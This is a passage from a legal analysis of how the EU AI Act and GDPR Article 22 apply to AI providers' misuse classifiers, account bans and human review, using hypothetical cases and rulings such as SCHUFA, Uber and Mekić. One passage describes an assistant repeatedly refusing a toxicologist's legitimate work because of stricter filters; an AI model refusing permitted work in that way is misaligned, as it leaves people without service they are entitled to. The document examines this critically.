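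### The intermediate reading

Under the intermediate reading, whether the ban applies depends on what each classifier is for and who receives its output. The ban would cover a private company that sets out to predict which people will commit crimes, but not one that learns about possible crimes while running its service.

The text of the ban supports a test of purpose, because it covers risk assessments made "in order to assess or predict" offending. The exclusion in paragraph 210 of the guidelines also depends on purpose. The intermediate reading is therefore closer to the guidelines than it first appears, since it applies paragraph 210 as written and treats the three situations as examples.

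A regulator would not have to accept whatever the company chose to call its system. Article 3(12) defines an AI system's intended purpose by reference to the provider's instructions, promotional material, statements and technical documentation. The training labels would be especially revealing in misuse monitoring, because they show whether the company trained the model to recognise harmful requests or dangerous people.

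Who receives the score is a weaker part of the test, because Article 5(1)(d) does not mention a recipient. It is better treated as evidence of purpose than as a separate condition. A score that only adjusts how cautiously the assistant answers may well be a product safety measure. But if staff use the same score to decide whom to report, the provider will find it much harder to argue that predicting crime is secondary.

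Companies could try to get around this reading by splitting a system up, with one model describing a user's mood and another turning the description into a risk level. For high-risk classification, the European Commission proposes to treat AI systems as one if they are part of a more complex system and their combined purpose or joint output materially influences a decision about an individual. The draft does not apply this rule to Article 5, but there is just as much reason there to prevent companies from circumventing the law through system design.

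This reading is harder to apply when a system has more than one purpose. A classifier for violent fixation might help a provider both direct distressed users to a crisis line and find potential attackers. The guidelines do not explain how important the second purpose can become before it is no longer secondary. This is still the most convincing reading for misuse monitoring, because it keeps ordinary fraud and abuse detection outside the ban without letting a company deliberately predict crime and call it product safety. The Commission has not expressly adopted this reading, and the Future of Privacy Forum does not discuss it.

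### Cases C and D, and a request from the police

The readings lead to different results only when a company acts on its own initiative and has little evidence beyond the user's profile.

| Situation | Narrow reading | Intermediate reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case C: a written attack plan, reviewed by a person and reported to the police | Ban does not cover the provider | Ban may cover the provider, but the written plan keeps the prediction lawful | Ban covers the provider, but the written plan keeps the prediction lawful |
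| Case D: violence inferred from mood and interests alone | Ban does not cover the provider if crime is secondary to safety | Banned if the provider built the model to predict violent crime | Banned |
| The police ask the provider to watch a user and assess the risk | Ban covers the provider; the result depends on the evidence | Same | Same |

The ban does not cover Case C on any reading. The report to the police does not change this, because a provider that decides for itself to report a user is not acting on behalf of the police.

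In Case D, the provider's best defence under the narrow reading is that it wants a safe product and that any prediction of crime is incidental. This is hard to argue because the model predicts future violence, and most serious violence is a crime. Evidence that the provider built the model to find users in crisis would help it under all three readings, because the ban covers only assessments of the risk of a criminal offence.

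Suppose the police ask the provider to watch the account of the user in Case D and assess how dangerous the user is. The provider is then acting on behalf of the police, so the ban can apply to it under all three readings. Whether the assessment is banned depends largely on what evidence the police already have. If a witness has seen the user buying ammunition and heard threats, and an officer has assessed this evidence, the AI supports a human assessment already based on facts, as the exclusion in Article 5(1)(d) requires. If the police have only a worried neighbour's description of a gloomy person who likes war films, and the provider adds a risk score based on the user's mood, the assessment is probably banned.

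If the assessment is lawful under Article 5, the system may become high-risk under point 6(d) once the new deadline passes. A single police request may not be enough, because the category depends on the system's intended purpose and the provider may have built its classifier for something else. A standing arrangement to score users for the police would fit the category much more clearly.

The request also has to be for a prediction. If the police only demand copies of stored chats, the provider is handing over evidence, not assessing anyone's risk of offending. A provider that voluntarily reports a user should therefore check what the police ask for in reply. A request for the conversation leaves the provider's role under the AI Act largely unchanged, but a request to keep monitoring the user and report any increase in risk may change it.

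### The ban on social scoring

Whatever the answer on crime prediction, Article 5(1)(c) of the AI Act applies to private companies. It concerns AI that evaluates or classifies people over a certain period, based on their social behaviour or on known, inferred or predicted personal characteristics. The practice is banned if the resulting score leads to either of two kinds of detrimental treatment:

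- treatment in a social context unrelated to the one in which the data originated;
- treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate to the person's social behaviour or its gravity.

*European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a post on Inside Privacy, a blog run by the law firm Covington & Burling, notes that the guidelines treat profiling, as defined in the GDPR, as a form of evaluation. The post contrasts two of the Commission's examples. An insurer that uses people's spending and other financial information to decide whether they can have life insurance engages in unacceptable social scoring, whereas certain financial credit scoring systems are legitimate.

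The European Commission also accepts that online platforms may profile users for safety, provided that the data are relevant and the users' treatment is proportionate to the misconduct. The Commission considers the data and the consequences, not whether crime was a primary or secondary concern. The same reasoning should apply to an AI assistant, whether or not it counts as an online platform under the Digital Services Act.

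In Case B, the freelancer's rising score is an evaluation over time, and losing the account is detrimental. The flags and the sanction come from the same service, so the contexts are related. The provider's risk is that closing the account could be disproportionate. Closure is easy to justify after repeated attempts at fraud, but harder if a classifier repeatedly misread harmless messages, particularly when the user depends on the assistant for work.

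The contexts might become unrelated if a company used the score outside the assistant. For example, if it also ran an email service and locked the freelancer out of their mailbox because of flags from the assistant, it would have to explain how those flags were related to email.

Case D is difficult here too, because the user has done nothing wrong and there is no misconduct to weigh the treatment against. Slightly more cautious answers about weapons might still be justified, since the burden on the user is small and the possible harm is great. Months of closer monitoring or a closed account would be much harder to justify on the basis of a predicted personality. A provider that avoids the crime-prediction ban under the narrow reading could therefore still breach Article 5 if it treats the user harshly enough.

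The two bans can also overlap. The European Commission considers its example of the tax authority searching for future tax criminals to fall under both. Cases A and C raise little concern about social scoring, because responding to one request or one plan does not normally involve evaluating a person over time.

### What changed in 2026

The EU amended Article 5 in July 2026. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows new bans on intimate images and child abuse material, but no change to the wording of the bans on social scoring and crime prediction.

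There had been little pressure for a wider revision. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) records that most member states at a consultation meeting saw no need to amend the list of bans at that stage. They cited a lack of practical experience, since the rules for enforcing the bans would apply only from August 2026. In a public consultation that drew 547 responses, slightly more than a tenth of respondents proposed further bans.

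The 2025 guidelines on crime prediction were still in use in May 2026, when the European Commission's draft on high-risk systems cited paragraphs 199 to 206 for the meaning of "solely". The draft does not announce a new position on private companies.

Recital 12 of the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lists "abuse detection mechanisms" among the safeguards that can prevent an AI system from producing the newly banned images. For providers that keep control of their systems, for example through a web interface, it adds methods for tracking and reporting misuse, in full compliance with privacy law. It would be strange if one paragraph of Article 5 encouraged providers to monitor misuse while another made all such monitoring illegal. But detecting an attempt to make a banned image means looking at what a user does, so the recital doesn't support predicting future violence from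 someone's mood.

The same law also affects who will choose between the readings. Under Recital 31, the AI Office has exclusive responsibility, with some exceptions, for AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group developed both. Anthropic's classifiers are versions of Claude, so they seem to fit this description. The AI Office is part of the Commission, which wrote the guidelines, so it is unlikely to start by fining a provider for something paragraph 211 appears to allow.

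A challenge is more likely to come from a user. According to Paul, Weiss, people affected by a banned practice can ask a national court for an injunction, although the Act gives them no express right to damages. A user in Case D would first have to discover that the model had assessed them, but could then seek an injunction without persuading the Commission first. The national court could ask the Court of Justice whether the ban covers private companies.

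## When a block or a ban is a solely automated decision with significant effects

Under Article 22(1) of the GDPR, people have a right not to face decisions that software makes about them without human involvement, if those decisions have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. This right applies whether or not a provider is trying to predict crime, so it can cover an account ban for reselling access, even though the AI Act's prohibition on crime prediction does not.

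In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), the CJEU (2023) split the rule into three conditions, and Article 22(1) applies only if a case meets all of them:

1. There is a decision.
2. The decision is based solely on automated processing, which may include profiling.
3. It has legal effects for the person or affects them to a similarly significant degree.

The Court also held that Article 22(1) is a prohibition in principle, even though it is worded as a right, so a provider can breach it even if no user objects. There are exceptions, such as for decisions necessary for a contract, but a provider needs an exception only if its decision meets all three conditions.

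The closest rulings concern a borrower, ride-hailing drivers and people whose posts a social network had restricted. They make it fairly clear what counts as a decision and what counts as human involvement. It is harder to say whether losing access to an AI assistant is a significant enough effect.

### How a score became a decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts. It compares each person with others with similar characteristics and assumes they will behave alike. SCHUFA gave a lender negative information about a woman identified in the judgment as OQ, and the lender then refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information,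 and that its business partners made the decisions.

Hesse's data protection commissioner declined to intervene, so OQ went to court. The judges in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether calculating the score could itself be a decision under Article 22, even though someone else decided on the loan.

The CJEU said that a credit score could itself be a solely automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court considered the term "decision" broad enough to cover the result of a calculation, because the GDPR does not define it and Recital 71 says a decision may include a "measure". Nobody disputed that the scoring was profiling. As for the effect on OQ, the German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

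The Court was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, because it would not have made a decision. The bank could not explain it either, because it generally did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

Not every score counts as a decision under the judgment. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the result rests on the German court's factual finding about how banks use the scores, so a score that a lender weighs against several other factors might fall outside Article 22.

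Eight months earlier, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had taken a similar view of a score much closer to misuse monitoring. Drivers for the ride-hailing company Ola wanted an explanation of the "fraud probability score" it calculated for them. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) explains that the court limited the right to an explanation to decisions under Article 22. The court nevertheless ordered Ola to provide the information, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary. This implies that the court considered the fraud score, or what Ola did with it, an Article 22 decision.

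A decision probably doesn't have to involve profiling to count as solely automated. The words "including profiling" suggest that profiling is only one form of automated processing, and the data protection authorities take the same view in their guidelines on automated decisions, known as WP251. They give the example of a speeding fine based purely on camera evidence, which is an automated decision without profiling. The fine would involve profiling if the issuing authority tracked the driver's habits over time and set the amount accordingly.

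Automatically closing an account after one hash match resembles the speed camera, while the rising score in Case B resembles the record of driving habits. Both can fall under Article 22. Recital 71 describes such decisions as evaluating "personal aspects" of someone, so a provider could argue that closure after a single match evaluates nobody, but the wording of Article 22(1) gives that argument little support.

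### A misuse score on a reviewer's screen

In Case B, the software closes the freelancer's account when the score passes a threshold. The closure is obviously a decision, even without *SCHUFA*. The judgment would become relevant if the provider started requiring an employee to confirm each closure. If the employee almost always agreed with the software, the score might still be the real decision.

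The argument that a misuse score is itself an automated decision follows the Court's reasoning in *SCHUFA*. The bank was formally free to lend to someone with a poor score, but the score still counted as a decision because banks almost never lent in such cases. A reviewer who closes nearly every account above the threshold draws strongly on the score in the same way.

However, the CJEU's argument about the gap in protection concerned situations "in which three stakeholders are involved". A provider that both calculates the score and closes the account can explain how it did each. A court would therefore have less reason to treat the score as a separate decision, and could simply examine whether the employee's review was genuine.

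The two approaches usually lead to the same result, because a review that adds nothing fails under both. They differ if reviewers read every case carefully and still agree with the software's result 98% of the time because the software is accurate. If "almost all cases" were the whole test, the score would still count as the decision. The second approach is more sensible here, because otherwise a provider would fall under Article 22 for having an accurate classifier.

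A high rate of agreement between reviewers and the software is hard to interpret, because careless reviewers would produce it too. A low rate shows more clearly that the software did not determine the result, as in the passenger-screening case, where staff rejected most of the hits.

The three-party problem arises again when one company calculates the misuse score and another uses it. A provider might buy scores from a specialist firm, or pass its own score to a business customer that then removes one of its end users. If the recipient relies heavily on the score but cannot explain it, the situation is very close to *SCHUFA*, and the firm that calculated the score may have taken an Article 22 decision.

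A flag that only puts a chat in a reviewer's queue affects the user's privacy, because an employee may then read the conversation, but it does not determine what happens to the account.

### What makes human review meaningful

A company cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "confirm". The national data protection authorities wrote in WP251 that a company must not fabricate human involvement. Under their test, a decision is still solely automated if someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish authority AEPD, repeats this test. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Hunton's *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*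 notes that this includes any additional information the affected person has provided.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this test in April 2023, in a case brought by four drivers whose accounts Uber had permanently deactivated for alleged fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber's software looked for fraud using dozens of rules, and the company said that two members of its risk team then made the final decision. Uber's written protocols described a reasonable review, in which the team had to consider other facts and circumstances as well as the software's findings.

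The court was not convinced of human involvement for three of the four drivers. Uber had not explained how the employees influenced the decisions, and nothing showed that anyone had contacted these drivers or let them give their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary of the case adds that the team worked in Kraków, and that Uber had not shown its investigations to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". The court found human involvement plausible for the fourth driver because Uber had held a personal interview before the deactivation.

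The interview mattered as evidence that a person had really dealt with the case. A provider may be able to show this in another way, such as with a reviewer's notes on the conversation, so the ruling does not necessarily require an interview before every ban. But it does show that a provider with no such evidence loses. Uber described a procedure but could not demonstrate what its staff had done in these particular cases.

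Twitter made a different argument in *Mekić v Twitter*. Its software had found the Dutch word for child pornography in a post by a user, Danny Mekić, and hidden his account and posts from search results. Twitter argued that the decision was not automated because people had set the detection system's parameters. Rechtbank Amsterdam (2024), the city's district court, rejected this because people design all automated systems. For a decision not to be solely automated, a person must take part in imposing the restriction itself. The court recognised human involvement only once someone with the power to change the restriction assessed it using all the relevant data.

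In Case B, therefore, an AI provider could not count its staff's work in writing the usage policy, training the classifier or choosing the threshold as human involvement in the decision.

Twitter looked at the post again and lifted the restriction after about five days because it was unjustified. Under the ruling, this did not change the nature of the original decision. Later review can correct mistakes, as Anthropic's successful appeals show, but an appeal does not turn a ban imposed by software alone into a human decision.

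Formal authority to overrule the software may not be enough either. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into categories. Advisers were allowed to override it, but they often could not do so effectively because of heavy workloads, poor training, unclear guidance and other factors. The example comes from a 2025 paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions. Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* summarises the paper.

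The EDPS (2025) defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions, which is a more demanding test than WP251's. A conscientious reviewer who considers everything but is no more accurate than the software would probably pass WP251's test but fail the EDPS's. However, the EDPS adopted the definition only for the purposes of its paper, and no court has to follow it.

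The Dutch data protection authority acknowledged in its *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) that what makes human intervention meaningful "has not yet been fully defined". For misuse monitoring, the clearest dividing line is whether the reviewer sees the evidence. An employee who sees only an account number, the label "violent extremism" and a score of 0.93 cannot consider all the relevant data, but one who reads the flagged messages in context and can dismiss the flag without asking anyone probably can.

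The human assessment that OpenAI described in April 2026 would probably be meaningful if staff carry it out in each case. The vaguer wording on the company's moderation page would not be enough to show that a person decided a particular case.

### Which effects count

The third condition has two alternatives. A decision with a legal effect changes a person's rights or legal status, and WP251 gives the cancellation of a contract as an example. Other decisions must affect the person in a similarly significant way. The district court in *Mekić* drew on the same guidelines, under which the effects must be great or important enough to deserve attention. The decision must have the potential to:

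- significantly affect the person's circumstances, behaviour or choices;
- have a prolonged or permanent effect on them; or
- in the most extreme cases, lead to their exclusion or to discrimination.

Since these are alternatives, a short restriction can be significant if it does enough damage while it lasts.

In the 2023 Uber case, the deactivations met the third condition in both ways. The drivers could no longer offer their services through the app, and the court also found that the deactivations had legal consequences because Uber had terminated its agreement with each driver.

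The Dutch data protection authority later went further, fining Uber €824,990,000 on 17 August 2026 for automated decisions about drivers. The fine followed a 2020 complaint by a French human rights group on behalf of more than 170 drivers. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by CNIL, the French authority that cooperated in the investigation, Uber's system temporarily deactivated accounts over suspected fraud. It also deactivated accounts over low customer ratings, some of them permanently. The Dutch authority found no human intervention at all and considered the effect significant because blocked drivers could not earn money through the app.

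The temporary deactivations are most relevant to AI providers. The Dutch authority treated the suspension itself as a decision that had to comply with Article 22, although many companies would regard suspending an account first and reviewing it later as a cautious compromise. Security Affairs' *When the Algorithm Fires You* quotes the authority's statement, which refers specifically to the income drivers lost while their accounts were deactivated.

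Reuters' *Netherlands* (2026) reports that Uber will appeal the fine. The company denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations, and says that the suspensions were usually brief and affected few drivers. It says it deactivated the accounts of 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. A court could reduce the fine on those grounds and still agree that a brief suspension has a significant effect, since the number of drivers suspended is little guide to how a suspension affects each of them.

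*Mekić* involved a much milder measure. Mekić could still use his account, but other people could not find him or his posts through search. He had shared a news article about European plans to scan private chats for child abuse material, and Twitter's software flagged the post as possible abuse content. Twitter did not tell him about the restriction, and he learned of it from other users.

Rechtbank Amsterdam considered this significant for two reasons. First, Mekić used the account to promote himself professionally, so reduced visibility affected his employment prospects. Second, if Twitter reported him to NCMEC, the American clearing house, he might face a criminal complaint in the United States and be refused entry to the country.

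The first reason is convincing, but the second goes rather far. Twitter had denied making any such report, and the court found insufficient evidence of one. If possible consequences are enough, even a routine flag could have a significant effect whenever a referral is conceivable. More cautious reasoning would count only consequences that realistically follow from the decision. The court accepted that Twitter may protect its platform and did not declare the restriction itself unlawful, but it criticised the company for failing to inform Mekić properly.

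ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) reports that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely rejected the company's attempt to redact its internal moderation notes as trade secrets. The blog describes no new ruling on whether the restriction was significant, so the district court's explanation remains the main guide on that point.

A court in Ghent, Belgium, also ruled against a social network, in *Vandendriessche v Meta*. According to BDK Advokati's *Recent judicial scrutiny of the shadow banning practices*, it held that Meta had breached the GDPR by not disclosing that it used automated decision-making, the logic involved and the expected consequences. Companies owe users this information at least for decisions under Article 22, so the ruling suggests that content moderation can meet the third condition. The ruling is less useful for judging how severe the effects must be.

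Restrictions on a social network can differ greatly in their effects. Removing one post affects only that post, while reducing an account's reach affects everything its owner publishes while the measure lasts. There is a similar difference between blocking one of an AI assistant's answers and placing a lasting limit on a user's account.

The British data protection regulator has addressed moderation more directly. Its 2024 guidance on content moderation accepts that an automated moderation decision can have a similarly significant effect, for example if it affects the income of someone who makes a living from their content. This is close to the reasoning about the Uber drivers. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since replaced the UK version of Article 22 with more permissive rules. These still depend on whether a decision is significant and whether a human was meaningfully involved,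 so the guidance remains a useful comparison, but it has no authority in an EU court.

### Is losing one of several assistants a serious loss?

A provider accused of automatically closing an account can argue that a ban is usually an inconvenience, because the user can open an account with a competitor within minutes, perhaps for free, and carry on working. A writer who loses one assistant still has their clients and can ask another assistant to check a draft, whereas an Uber driver who loses access to the app also loses the customers who use it. On this reading, Article 22 is meant for more serious matters, such as loans and jobs.

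Someone refused a loan can apply to another bank, and a rejected job applicant can look for other vacancies, which weakens the comparison with loans and jobs. Recital 71 still gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a significant decision, so the availability of alternatives cannot be enough to make a decision insignificant. How good the alternatives are and how hard it is to switch also matter.

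Switching may be easy for someone who uses an assistant to plan dinner, but it is harder for someone who has built months of work around stored conversations, uploaded documents and customised instructions, especially if the ban comes without warning and cuts off access to that material. Signing up again may not help, since OpenAI may try to keep banned users out.

The opposing reading therefore looks at how much the individual depends on the service. *Mekić* supports this approach, because the court considered what the account meant for Mekić professionally rather than what a hidden account means for an average user. The Uber decisions also focus on income. WP251 acknowledges, in its discussion of advertising, that processing with little impact on most people can significantly affect vulnerable people.

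This reading is hard to apply because a provider usually does not know whether a user depends on the assistant, and can hardly find out without collecting more personal data. An automatic ban that is lawful for one user might be unlawful for another whose account looks the same. A careful provider would therefore have to treat every closure as potentially significant, or at least every closure of an account that is paid or plainly used for work.

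The argument about legal effects could make much of this dispute unnecessary. A user has a contract with the provider, generally even for a free account, and closing the account normally ends it. If cancelling a contract is a legal effect, as WP251 says, Article 22 covers the closure even if the user can easily find another assistant. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal treated the end of Uber's agreements with its drivers as a legal effect.

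Providers can still object that the word "similarly" implies that legal effects must be significant too. It would be odd if Article 22 protected people against losing a free account they had used twice, but not against a harmful measure that left their contract intact. The Uber drivers had lost their income as well as their contracts, so the Amsterdam court did not have to decide whether ending a trivial contract would be enough, and the CJEU has not decided this either.

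The wording of Article 22(1) favours users because it requires significance only for effects that are not legal. To exclude minor contracts, a court would have to read an additional threshold into the text. Automatic closure of an account therefore probably meets the third condition in most cases, and the user's dependence on the service is a strong second argument. For measures that leave the contract in place, such as suspensions, usage limits and stricter filters, that dependence is likely to be the deciding factor.

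### A refusal, a closed account and a gloomy user

In Case A, the assistant automatically refuses a single request for weapon instructions. The refusal may be a decision if the term is read broadly, but Article 22 does not apply because the effect is minor. The user loses one answer but can ask about anything else, keeps the account, and is not given a lasting score.

Repeated refusals could have a significant effect. A toxicologist whose paid assistant refuses almost every question about poisons has lost most of the service's value. If the refusals depend only on the questions, the product is probably just poor, since everyone faces the same restriction. But if the provider applies stricter filters to the toxicologist's account because of earlier flags, it has taken a decision about that person, and the effect on their work starts to matter. Anthropic's "enhanced safety filters" could produce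 this situation when a classifier repeatedly flags legitimate work as misuse.

Case B meets all three conditions with little difficulty. Software closes the freelancer's account, and nobody at the company reads the messages first. The closure ends the contract. It also affects the freelancer's paid work, which depends on the assistant, though less directly than a deactivation affects an Uber driver, because the freelancer's clients do not come from the provider and may be willing to wait while the freelancer moves to another service. If a court did not accept that ending the contract is a legal effect, it would want to know how much work the freelancer lost and how long the move took.

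The result in Case B means that the provider needs an exception to the prohibition, and one may apply. The closure may still have been right, because the freelancer may have tried to defraud people.

Case B would fall outside Article 22 if an employee opened the flagged messages, checked whether they broke the rules and was free to keep the account open, but not if the employee confirmed 400 closures an hour from a list of scores.

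Case D, the prediction of violence from mood and interests, is less certain. If the system applies the closer monitoring and stricter limits automatically, the case probably meets the first two conditions. The limits are a measure that affects a particular person, and after *SCHUFA* a prediction can be a decision even if it does not itself produce the consequences.

The effect depends on the measure. If the assistant only gives vaguer answers about weapons, the effect is slight. Closer monitoring is more intrusive, but the user may never notice it, and it takes nothing away from them. The provider could argue that it has only prepared for a later decision, which a person may take.

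In *Mekić*, the district court took into account what could follow from a restriction, which helps the user here. A prediction of violence could lead to a closed account or a report to the police, and either would be more serious than a few vague answers. This argument is strong if the provider's procedure links the prediction to these steps, for example by reporting users above a certain score after a cursory check, but much weaker if the prediction only adjusts the assistant's tone. Treating someone as dangerous because they sound depressed may also amount to discrimination, which WP251 describes as one of the most serious effects.

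The new safeguards OpenAI announced in October 2026 differ in how significantly they affect users. Giving more conservative answers to users who show warning signs is unlikely to be significant on its own. Automatically ending a chat is a little more serious, but the user can presumably start another. Pausing the whole account is much closer to Uber's temporary deactivations, especially for a user who needs the assistant for work. Whether Article 22 can apply at all would depend on a reviewer's involvement before the pause.

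### A developer without access

A developer's situation is often closer to the Uber cases than the freelancer's. Suppose someone runs a small translation app that sends every request to an AI model through a paid interface. The provider's software detects too many violations and shuts off access overnight. The app stops working, its subscribers ask for refunds, and the developer immediately loses income. Another provider's model may be available, but the developer has to connect it, rewrite the instructions and test the results before the app can go back online.

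If the developer works alone and holds the account in their own name, an automatic shutdown is likely to meet the third condition on either reading of significance. Ending the contract is a legal effect, and the loss of income fits the Dutch authority's reasoning. Even a suspension of a few days could be enough. Warnings like the ones Anthropic sends to businesses may give the developer time to react, but they do not add human involvement to the decision.

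The app's users may have written all the offending messages, so closing the developer's account looks less like profiling the developer. This doesn't affect whether Article 22 applies if, as WP251 suggests, the article doesn't require profiling. A reviewer still needs to look at the messages, because an account full of violations may belong to a careless developer, a malicious one or one whose app somebody else is abusing.

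If a company holds the account, it cannot invoke Article 22, however badly the shutdown damages its business, because the GDPR protects only natural persons. The company's employees are not parties to its contract with the provider, and they will usually find it difficult to show that a decision about their employer was a decision about them.

When a provider bans a one-person company, it formally ends a contract with a legal entity, which has no rights under Article 22. But the decision may rest on messages that the owner wrote, and the owner loses their income. A court that followed *SCHUFA*'s broad approach could conclude that the decision significantly affected the owner personally, even though its legal effect was on the company. A provider that treats all business accounts as outside Article 22 would therefore risk being wrong about its smallest customers.

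## When automated bans are still allowed, and what users are owed

In Case B, software closes a freelancer's account after months of flags, and nobody reads the messages first. If Article 22 covers the closure, as it probably does, the provider needs one of the three exceptions in Article 22(2):

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the user;
- EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down safeguards;
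- the user has explicitly consented.

This list does not include legitimate interest. A provider's interest in preventing misuse may justify scanning messages, but it does not allow software alone to make a decision with significant effects.

### Is an instant ban necessary for the contract?

The contract exception is the provider's best chance of justifying an automated ban. The provider can argue that the user agreed to the usage rules, that it cannot run a safe service without enforcing them, and that it has too many users to enforce them by hand.

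The CJEU interprets contractual necessity strictly. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21), a 2023 case about Facebook's use of personal data, it held that processing must be objectively indispensable for a purpose integral to what the contract offers the user, and that there must be no workable, less intrusive alternative. The Court was interpreting Article 6, which covers data processing in general, but a looser test for automated decisions would be odd because the GDPR treats them as more dangerous.

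In its 2019 guidelines on contracts, the European Data Protection Board takes the view that monitoring and profiling customers to prevent fraud probably goes beyond what a contract with them requires. The freelancer pays for an assistant, and the provider can supply one without scoring the account. But the Board accepts that ordinary steps in a contractual relationship, such as payment reminders, are part of performing the contract. Ending a contract because the customer broke it is arguably such a step, even if the months of scoring beforehand are not.

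The argument about numbers has some official support. In WP251, the data protection authorities give the example of an employer that receives tens of thousands of job applications and may need software to sift out the irrelevant ones. Anthropic banned about 63,000 accounts a day in the first half of 2026. If each ban took five minutes to review, the company would need more than 650 reviewers working eight hours every day. But banned users filed only about 2,200 appeals a day, which 23 reviewers could handle at the same speed.

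A less intrusive option would be to suspend the account, tell the user why, and close it only after a person has reviewed the case. Most people who create accounts in bulk to send spam will never reply to the notice. Closing their accounts without review would still be an automated decision, but it would be much easier to justify as necessary than closing the account of someone who asks to be heard.

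After the Dutch fine against Uber, a provider should assume that an automatic suspension may need an exception too. The provider can more easily show that a suspension is necessary if it is short and the danger is immediate, for example if someone has hijacked an account and is using it to write malware. The provider may also be able to switch off one function and leave the rest of the account working.

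Case B was not that urgent, because the flags accumulated over months and an employee could have read the messages at any point. Even if the last flag justified an immediate suspension, permanent closure was not necessary before someone had read the messages. The contract exception therefore probably does not cover the ban in Case B, although the CJEU has not applied the exception to an account ban in any ruling.

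### A law or the user's consent

The second exception requires a law that applies to the provider. Recital 71 of the GDPR mentions laws that expressly authorise automated decisions to prevent fraud or to keep a service secure and reliable, but a recital cannot authorise such decisions itself.

No EU law appears to authorise AI providers to ban users without human involvement. The Digital Services Act regulates how certain services suspend users, but requiring a service to act against misuse does not authorise it to do so without human involvement. A recital in the 2026 amendments to the AI Act mentions abuse detection among the safeguards against banned images, but recitals are not legally binding.

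National laws do not obviously fill the gap. Irish law matters most, because OpenAI and Anthropic serve European users through Irish subsidiaries. Section 57 of Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018 permits automated decisions that another enactment authorises or requires, so the provider would still need to find such an enactment. Germany's additional exception concerns insurance claims. The Dutch exception covers legal obligations and public-interest tasks but excludes decisions based on profiling. A provider in Case B cannot rely on any of these exceptions.

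A provider could ask for explicit consent to automated bans through a tick-box on its sign-up page, but consent must be specific and freely given, and users must be able to withdraw it at any time. Accepting the terms of service as a whole is not explicit consent to automated bans. Consent is hardly free if people cannot use the assistant without ticking the box, and a user who expects a ban can withdraw consent first.

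A provider could give users a real choice between automated enforcement and human review. But honest users might choose human review because it is safer for them, and dishonest users might choose it because it is slower. Consent is therefore a poor basis for enforcing rules against people who may be breaking them, and nothing in Case B suggests that the freelancer consented to automated enforcement.

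### Human intervention, a hearing and a right to contest

A provider that qualifies for the contract or consent exception must still give the user the safeguards in Article 22(3), which include at least the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If the provider relies instead on a law that authorises the automated decision, that law must contain suitable safeguards.

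The human intervention must be as meaningful as the human review that would have kept the decision outside Article 22. A provider that uses a second model to reject the freelancer's appeal has not provided human intervention, however good the model is.

Article 22(3) does not explicitly require the hearing to come before the ban. If the danger is immediate, a provider can reasonably ban the user first and hear them afterwards, but in Case B it could have warned the freelancer after the third or fourth flag. A late hearing also does the freelancer more harm, because clients may have left by the time the provider admits a mistake.

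Users can contest a decision only if they can see what it was based on, and closing an account may cut off access to the chats that would clear them. A provider should therefore give the user copies of the flagged messages and keep the surrounding conversations until the dispute is over.

Providers such as Anthropic can keep a classifier's scores for years after deleting the flagged text. If a provider closed an account in the fourth year partly because of a score from the first, the text might be gone. No reviewer could then check whether the classifier had been right, and the user could not meaningfully contest the score. A provider can avoid this problem by ignoring any score whose text it has deleted.

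### Sensitive data

Article 22(4) sets a stricter rule for decisions based on the special categories of data in Article 9, which include health, political opinions, religion and sexual orientation. Such a decision needs suitable safeguards and either the user's explicit consent or an EU or national law that serves a substantial public interest, so contractual necessity is not enough.

People tell AI assistants a great deal about their health and beliefs, and the CJEU interprets these categories of sensitive data broadly. In *OT* (C-184/20), a 2022 case about Lithuanian anti-corruption declarations, it held that publishing the name of someone's partner could involve sensitive data because the name indirectly revealed the person's sexual orientation. An inference about a user's depression or religious extremism can therefore be sensitive data even if the user never mentions either.

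Much depends on whether a decision is *based on* this data. If the freelancer mentions an illness while asking for a forged invoice, a ban for the forgery is not based on the illness. The distinction is harder to draw with an extremism classifier, because a political or religious view is often part of what it detects.

If the model in Case D infers a mental health condition from the user's mood, the provider would need explicit consent to that use of health data, or a law that permits it, to automatically pause the account because of the prediction under Article 22(4). It is unlikely to have either.

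### The right to an explanation

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, at least those covered by Article 22. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the individual result. The CJEU largely settled the question on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22).

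A mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer, identified as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check suggested that CK could not afford it. Dun & Bradstreet, which had carried out the check, was ordered to explain the logic behind it but did not provide enough information. When the Vienna city authorities declined to enforce the order, CK went to court again, and the Viennese judges asked the CJEU what Dun & Bradstreet had to disclose.

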